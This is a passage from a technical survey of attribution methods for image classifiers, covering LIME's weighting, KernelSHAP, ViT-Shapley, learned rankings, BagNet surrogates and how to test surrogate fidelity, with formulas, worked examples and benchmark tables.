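LIME changes pixels and doesn't use feature maps, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that a feature-map cell describes the pixels at the same position in the image. However, as with other masking methods, its masks can affect the prediction in ways other than hiding pixels.

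A fit with two segments shows how the weights affect the result. Suppose the network computes the earlier AND function, which outputs 1 only when both segments are visible.

| Visible segments | Output | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 0 | 0.503 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.503 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.0003 |

By symmetry, both segments get the same coefficient c. With an intercept b, the linear model predicts b + 2c, b + c, b + c and b. The last row has almost no weight, so the fit only needs b + 2c = 1 and b + c = 0. This gives c = 1, the same score as occlusion. If all four rows had equal weight, the best fit would be c = ½ and b = −¼. Changing ν, a software setting unrelated to the network, can therefore double the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) warned in *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of LIME, that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss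 important features.

### What the coefficients converge to

With 60 segments, the weights do little to focus the fit on copies close to the photograph. About 95% of the altered copies have between 23 and 37 hidden segments, and their weights range only from 0.69 to 0.31. Copies with one or two hidden segments almost never occur. The software's default fit therefore reflects how the network behaves when about half of the image is missing. Ribeiro and colleagues' original version also varied the number of visible segments at random, which produces more copies close to the photograph.

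Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their guarantee requires a number of copies proportional to d⁷e^(4/ν²), which is about 10⁴⁰ for 60 segments and the default ν, so it has no practical force. In their example with a handwritten digit, though, 1,000 copies already gave coefficients close to the predicted ones. When all copies have equal weight, the limit is

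β_j = 2 (E[f | segment j visible] − E[f])

LIME's coefficient for segment j is the average output with the segment visible minus the average output with it hidden. It equals Σ_{T∋j} a(T) / 2^(|T|−1), where the a(T) are the joint terms introduced earlier. For a joint term of p segments, the Shapley value credits each segment with 1/p of the term, while LIME credits each with 1/2^(p−1) of it.

Garreau and Mardaoui apply the result to a shape detector, a function that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a shape is bright. If the shape lies within one segment, that segment correctly gets 1 and all others get 0. If it crosses p segments, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). They consider this sensible because the relevant segments share the credit evenly. But the total credit shrinks quickly:

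| Segments crossed by the shape | Coefficient of each | Sum | Variance explained by the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1% |

The last column is p/(2^p − 1) for equal weights. With ten segments, hiding any one of them removes the entire output, yet LIME gives each a coefficient close to zero. The fit is poor, which would alert a user who checked it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and presenting it with the explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui also point out that the coefficient halves even if only a tiny part of the shape crosses into a second segment, so the result depends on where the segmentation algorithm places the boundaries.

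For a linear network with weight λ_u on pixel u, the limit is

β_j = Σ_{u in segment j} λ_u (x_u − x̄_u)

where x̄_u is the fill colour. If a segment has a perfectly uniform colour, filling it with its mean changes nothing, so its coefficient is zero however much the network relies on that colour. The default segmentation looks for areas of similar colour, which makes this a common problem. Some behaviour is also beyond any fit of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which the presence or absence of segments cannot explain.

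For a smooth network, summing integrated gradients within each segment should give results similar to LIME's. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-scoring segments from each method, measuring overlap as the number of segments in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, but only 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3 on ImageNet photographs. At 0.35, the lists share between two and three of their five segments. Random choices would give an overlap of about 0.05. The comparison does not show which list is more faithful.

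### KernelSHAP changes the weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the linear fit but chose weights that make its coefficients equal to the Shapley values. For M segments, of which m are visible, the weight is

π(m) = (M − 1) / [(M choose m) · m · (M − m)]

KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the complete image and the fully hidden one, so the fit must match the network's output on both exactly, and the scores add up to the difference between those two outputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) presents KernelSHAP as one case of a general problem in which the user chooses a simple model, a way of altering the input and a loss. The table gives the coefficient of each segment for three functions, ignoring LIME's penalty on large coefficients.

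| Fit | AND of two segments | OR of two segments | AND of three segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ν = 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

These fits all use the same network outputs, so their results differ only because of the weights. With 196 patches, KernelSHAP gives images with exactly one visible patch 49 times as much total weight as images with 98 visible patches. Images with exactly one hidden patch get the same total weight as those with one visible patch. By default, almost all the images that LIME's software samples have about half of their patches visible.

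Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's weights, which they call heuristic, do not recover the Shapley values. KernelSHAP's scores therefore have a clearer mathematical meaning, but like all Shapley values, they are the same for AND and OR.

### Explainers that predict the scores in one run

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports that KernelSHAP must run a vision transformer more than 100,000 times per image to converge. The paper's method, ViT-Shapley, moves this computation into training.

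Covert and colleagues first made a copy of the classifier that tolerates missing patches. They removed patches by attention masking, which gives a patch's token no weight in any attention layer. Without further training, predictions drifted from the original ones once more than about a quarter of the patches were missing. They therefore fine-tuned the copy to reproduce the classifier's prediction for the complete image from random subsets of its patches.

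Next they train a second transformer, the explainer, which receives the complete image and outputs a score φ_i for every patch and class. Its loss is

E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i)²]

where v(S) is the fine-tuned copy's probability for the class when only the patches in S are visible. Training samples the subsets according to KernelSHAP's weights and forces the scores to add up to v(all patches) − v(∅). This is KernelSHAP's regression, but with one network fitted for all images, so training never requires a correct Shapley value.

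Covert and colleagues prove that

expected error ≤ √(2H (L − L*))

Here L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values and H is 1 + ½ + … + 1/195, or about 5.85, for 196 patches. If L exceeded L* by 0.0001, the length of the vector of 196 errors could average at most 0.034. But L* is above zero whenever patches interact, and its value for a real classifier is unknown, so the training loss alone isn't enough to determine how accurate the scores are. In a direct comparison, ViT-Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP was after roughly 120,000 runs.

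The table gives insertion and deletion areas on ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and on MURA, a set of X-rays of bones and joints.

| Method | Insertion, photographs | Deletion, photographs | Insertion, X-rays | Deletion, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
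| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random ranking | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

These scores favour ViT-Shapley because they come from the same fine-tuned copy used to train its explainer. ViT-Shapley still led when Covert and colleagues measured accuracy with a separately trained classifier. For classes other than the correct one, the correlation between its attribution scores and the effects of removing patches was 0.672, compared with 0.294 for integrated gradients and about −0.67 for most other methods.

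The fine-tuned copy may rely on different evidence from the original classifier. Ideally, it predicts the original's average output given the visible patches. Suppose the original outputs "bicycle" only when it detects both wheels and a frame, and the two always appear together in the training photographs. When the copy receives the wheels alone, its best prediction is "bicycle", because a frame was almost certainly there too. The same applies to the frame alone, so the copy computes an OR where the original computes an AND. A map of the copy therefore shows which patches help predict the original's output, and these can differ from the patches the original needs to produce it.

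### Learning a ranking directly

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer on the deletion and insertion areas instead of on Shapley values. These areas depend on the order of the regions, which changes in sudden jumps, so ordinary gradient training does not work. Their method, AHA, replaces the sorted order with a soft version in which a region can be, say, 70% in first place and 30% in second. Gradients can then pass from the classifier's output through the partly masked image to the explainer.

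The table gives results for ViT-B/16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. The confidence drop is the average confidence lost after the map dims the low-scoring parts of the image. TIS removes sets of tokens and records the effect, while MDA searches for the best order of patches for each image.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Confidence drop | Seconds per image |
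|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 0.547 |

AHA matches much slower methods in a single run, and a few extra training steps on the test image give it the best deletion and insertion areas. AHA optimises these two measures, so, as with the greedy searches, good results on them are weak evidence of faithfulness. TIS still has the smallest confidence drop, a measure AHA did not optimise. Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on other removal tests and on object outlines.

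Separate evidence is needed to show that the classifier used the sharp edges in AHA's maps. The explainer takes its features from DINOv3, not from the classifier, and its training ranked only regions 8 to 32 pixels wide. Finer outlines may therefore trace object edges that DINOv3 detects, even if the classifier never used them.

Similar ranking methods exist for the internal parts of language models. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) argues that the impossibility theorem for complete and linear scores does not apply to its method, because the method learns a ranking that optimises a chosen task.

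### BagNets as stand-ins for other networks

BagNets could serve as patch-based surrogates, with one set of patch scores for every image. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet logits correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. A linear prediction from BagNet-33's logits would therefore explain about 77% of the variance in VGG-16's. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since both networks learned the same labels and usually give the correct class a high logit. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint.

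In a second comparison, they used BagNet heatmaps to decide which parts of an image to hide from another network. They masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability the network still gave the leading class. A lower value means the map found pixels that mattered more to the prediction. DeepLIFT, one of the competing methods, scores each pixel by how much it contributes to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a reference image.

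| Network masked | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

For ResNet-50, BagNet-17's map did better than both attribution methods, even though BagNet-17 had no access to ResNet-50 and those methods had full access. Brendel and Bethge conclude that image parts relevant to BagNets are similarly relevant to ordinary networks.

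However, the pixel-level methods tend to be noisy, which is a disadvantage when choosing whole squares to mask, and the comparison did not include occlusion. Masking the most distinctive parts of an object would also harm the predictions of most accurate classifiers, regardless of exactly how they reach them. The table also shows that a closer match in predictions does not guarantee a more useful map. BagNet-33 matches VGG-16's logits better than BagNet-17 does, but its map is worse at finding the pixels VGG-16 depends on. One likely reason is that a 33-pixel patch locates evidence less precisely.

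Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that preserves local features but destroys their overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such images much harder to recognise. The algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden activations, which may help VGG-16, and it does not work for ResNets or DenseNets.

### The interaction test

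A BagNet adds up evidence from separate patches, so it can only stand in for networks that do roughly the same. Brendel and Bethge tested this by dividing each image into a grid of squares q pixels wide and choosing every second square in every second row. They filled the chosen squares with their mean colour, first one at a time and then all together. If δ_i is the change to square i, the two quantities to compare are

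joint effect = z(x) − z(x + Σ_i δ_i)

sum of separate effects = Σ_i [z(x) − z(x + δ_i)]

In a BagNet, the joint effect of removing two squares equals the sum of their separate effects when the squares are further apart than the network's patch width. For AND and OR, the joint effect is 1, but the separate effects add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

Using correlations across images, Brendel and Bethge found few interactions in VGG-16 between image squares more than about 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so BagNets are less suitable stand-ins for them.

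The correlation can miss a strong interaction because it ignores scale. Suppose the effects of hiding the squares separately add up to 2, 4 and 6 in three images, while the effects of hiding them together are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1, even though the joint effect is only half the sum in every image. Reporting the slope as well would reveal this. The test also leaves about three quarters of the image visible throughout, so it cannot detect an interaction between a masked square and one that always stays visible.

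The test dates from 2019 and includes no transformers. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained transformers while controlling how much information their tokens could exchange. A small transformer without attention, which processes every patch separately and averages the results, reached 69.2% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The same network with ordinary attention reached 78.2%. To train models between these extremes, Murphy placed a noisy channel after each of the 36 attention heads and penalised the information passing through it. Allowing about one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and one nat per patch added about 2 more.

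A network can therefore achieve most of the transformer's accuracy on this task without any exchange between patches. This doesn't show that the ordinary transformer makes its predictions that way. When Murphy applied the classification head to individual tokens, those in the ordinary transformer agreed much more than those in the network without attention, which often favoured the equivalent of more than 50 different classes per image.

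### Matching predictions and matching reasons

Two networks with accuracies of 69.2% and 78.2% must give the same answer for at least 47.4% of images, because both are correct on at least that many. They can agree for different reasons. Let x1 be 1 if a photograph shows wheels and x2 be 1 if it shows a frame, and suppose ordinary photographs show both or neither.

| Image | Network: x1·x2 | Surrogate A: x1 | Surrogate B: (x1 + x2)/2 |
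|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and frame | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Frame only | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Both surrogates match the network perfectly on ordinary photographs, but surrogate A attributes the whole prediction to the wheels, while surrogate B divides it equally between the wheels and the frame. Neither computes the same function as the network, and this can be detected only on the altered images. More ordinary photographs would not help, because they never contain wheels without a frame.

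Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022), in *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, make the opposite inference, that networks with similar maps make their predictions for similar reasons. They trained ResNet-50 on random 96×96 crops of ImageNet photographs and averaged its predictions over crops at test time. This gave 72.4% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for training on whole images. They then fed separate 32×32 patches to a crop-trained network and an ordinary one and found that the heatmaps looked nearly the same. For one photograph, the maps were similar even though one network predicted "desk" and the other "desktop computer".

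The evidence consists of example pictures, and the method removes the context whose influence is in question. An ordinary ResNet-50 might respond to an isolated keyboard patch as the crop-trained network does, but combine that patch with the rest of the desk when given the whole photograph. Madala and colleagues themselves suggest that the two networks may combine patch evidence differently.

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets on ImageNet labels, not on the outputs of the networks they compared. To make a BagNet a true surrogate, one would fit its patch scores s(x_k) to another network's logit z by minimising

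Σ_x [z(x) − (1/K) Σ_k s(x_k)]²

Training a BagNet on the network's predictions is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce a "teacher" network's outputs. It would make the predictions agree more closely, but the BagNet still could not represent interactions between distant patches. In the earlier task, the output is 1 if two distant marks have the same colour and 0 if they differ. If all four colour combinations are equally common, the best-fitting sum of patch scores is ½ for every image. The fitted BagNet would then explain none of the variation in the outputs of a teacher that solves the task perfectly.

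Experiments with other students suggest that distillation does not automatically make a student predict for the same reasons as its teacher. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) distilled a convolutional B-cos network into a B-cos transformer. With ordinary distillation, the student's explanations still showed a 16-pixel pattern from its own patch grid. Adding a loss term that compares the two networks' explanations raised agreement with the teacher's predictions from 70.1% to 71.8% and made the student's explanations more like the teacher's.

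*Transferring Visual Explanations* (Czufarow and Babin, 2026) distilled ResNet-152 into ResNet-34 under five settings. The student's accuracy was 71.6% when the teacher's outputs had 90% of the weight in the loss and 74.0% when they had 10%. Under every setting, a smaller share of the Guided Grad-CAM map fell on the object than in the undistilled student, and the smallest drop was about 8%. The maps were scored against object outlines, not against the teacher's maps, so the results do not show whether the student's predictions depend on the same image features as the teacher's. Guided Grad-CAM also includes guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation check.

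### Testing fidelity on changed images

A surrogate can support claims about what a network relies on only if both respond similarly when the image changes. Let Δf be the drop in the network's logit after a change and Δg the drop in the surrogate's. A suitable measure of error is

error = Σ (Δf − Δg)² / Σ Δf²

summed over many changes. A perfect surrogate scores 0, and one that always predicts no change scores 1. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises effects of the wrong size. In the bicycle example, hiding the wheels, the frame or both lowers the network's output by 1 each time. Surrogate A predicts drops of 1, 0 and 1, for an error of 0.33, while surrogate B predicts ½, ½ and 1, for an error of 0.17.

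Researchers should test a surrogate by changing single regions of the image, to check whether it relies on the same places as the network, and pairs of regions, to measure the interactions that a linear or patch-based surrogate leaves out. For LIME, this means testing the linear model on copies with only one or two segments hidden, which its default sampling almost never produces. The tests should also include fills that were not used to fit the surrogate, since one fitted to grey squares may have learned how the network reacts to them.

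Comparing a surrogate with the network on unchanged images is still useful if the comparison focuses on the network's mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most images because both are usually right, so predicting the same wrong class is better evidence that they use the same features. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet-33 and ordinary networks do poorly on similar classes, but this doesn't show that they make the same mistakes on the same photographs.

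A surrogate's error of, say, 0.3 is hard to judge without a reference point. Retraining the network from a different random initialization would provide one. If the surrogate predicts the effects of input changes on the original network no better than the retrained network does, the surrogate's map may describe what networks of this kind tend to learn for the task, rather than what the original learned.

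The basic test for BagNets takes little compute. Covering each square of a 7×7 grid in turn in 1,000 photographs takes 50,000 runs, including the unaltered images. At the speeds Brendel and Bethge report, this would take ResNet-50 about a minute and a half and BagNet-33 a little over five minutes.
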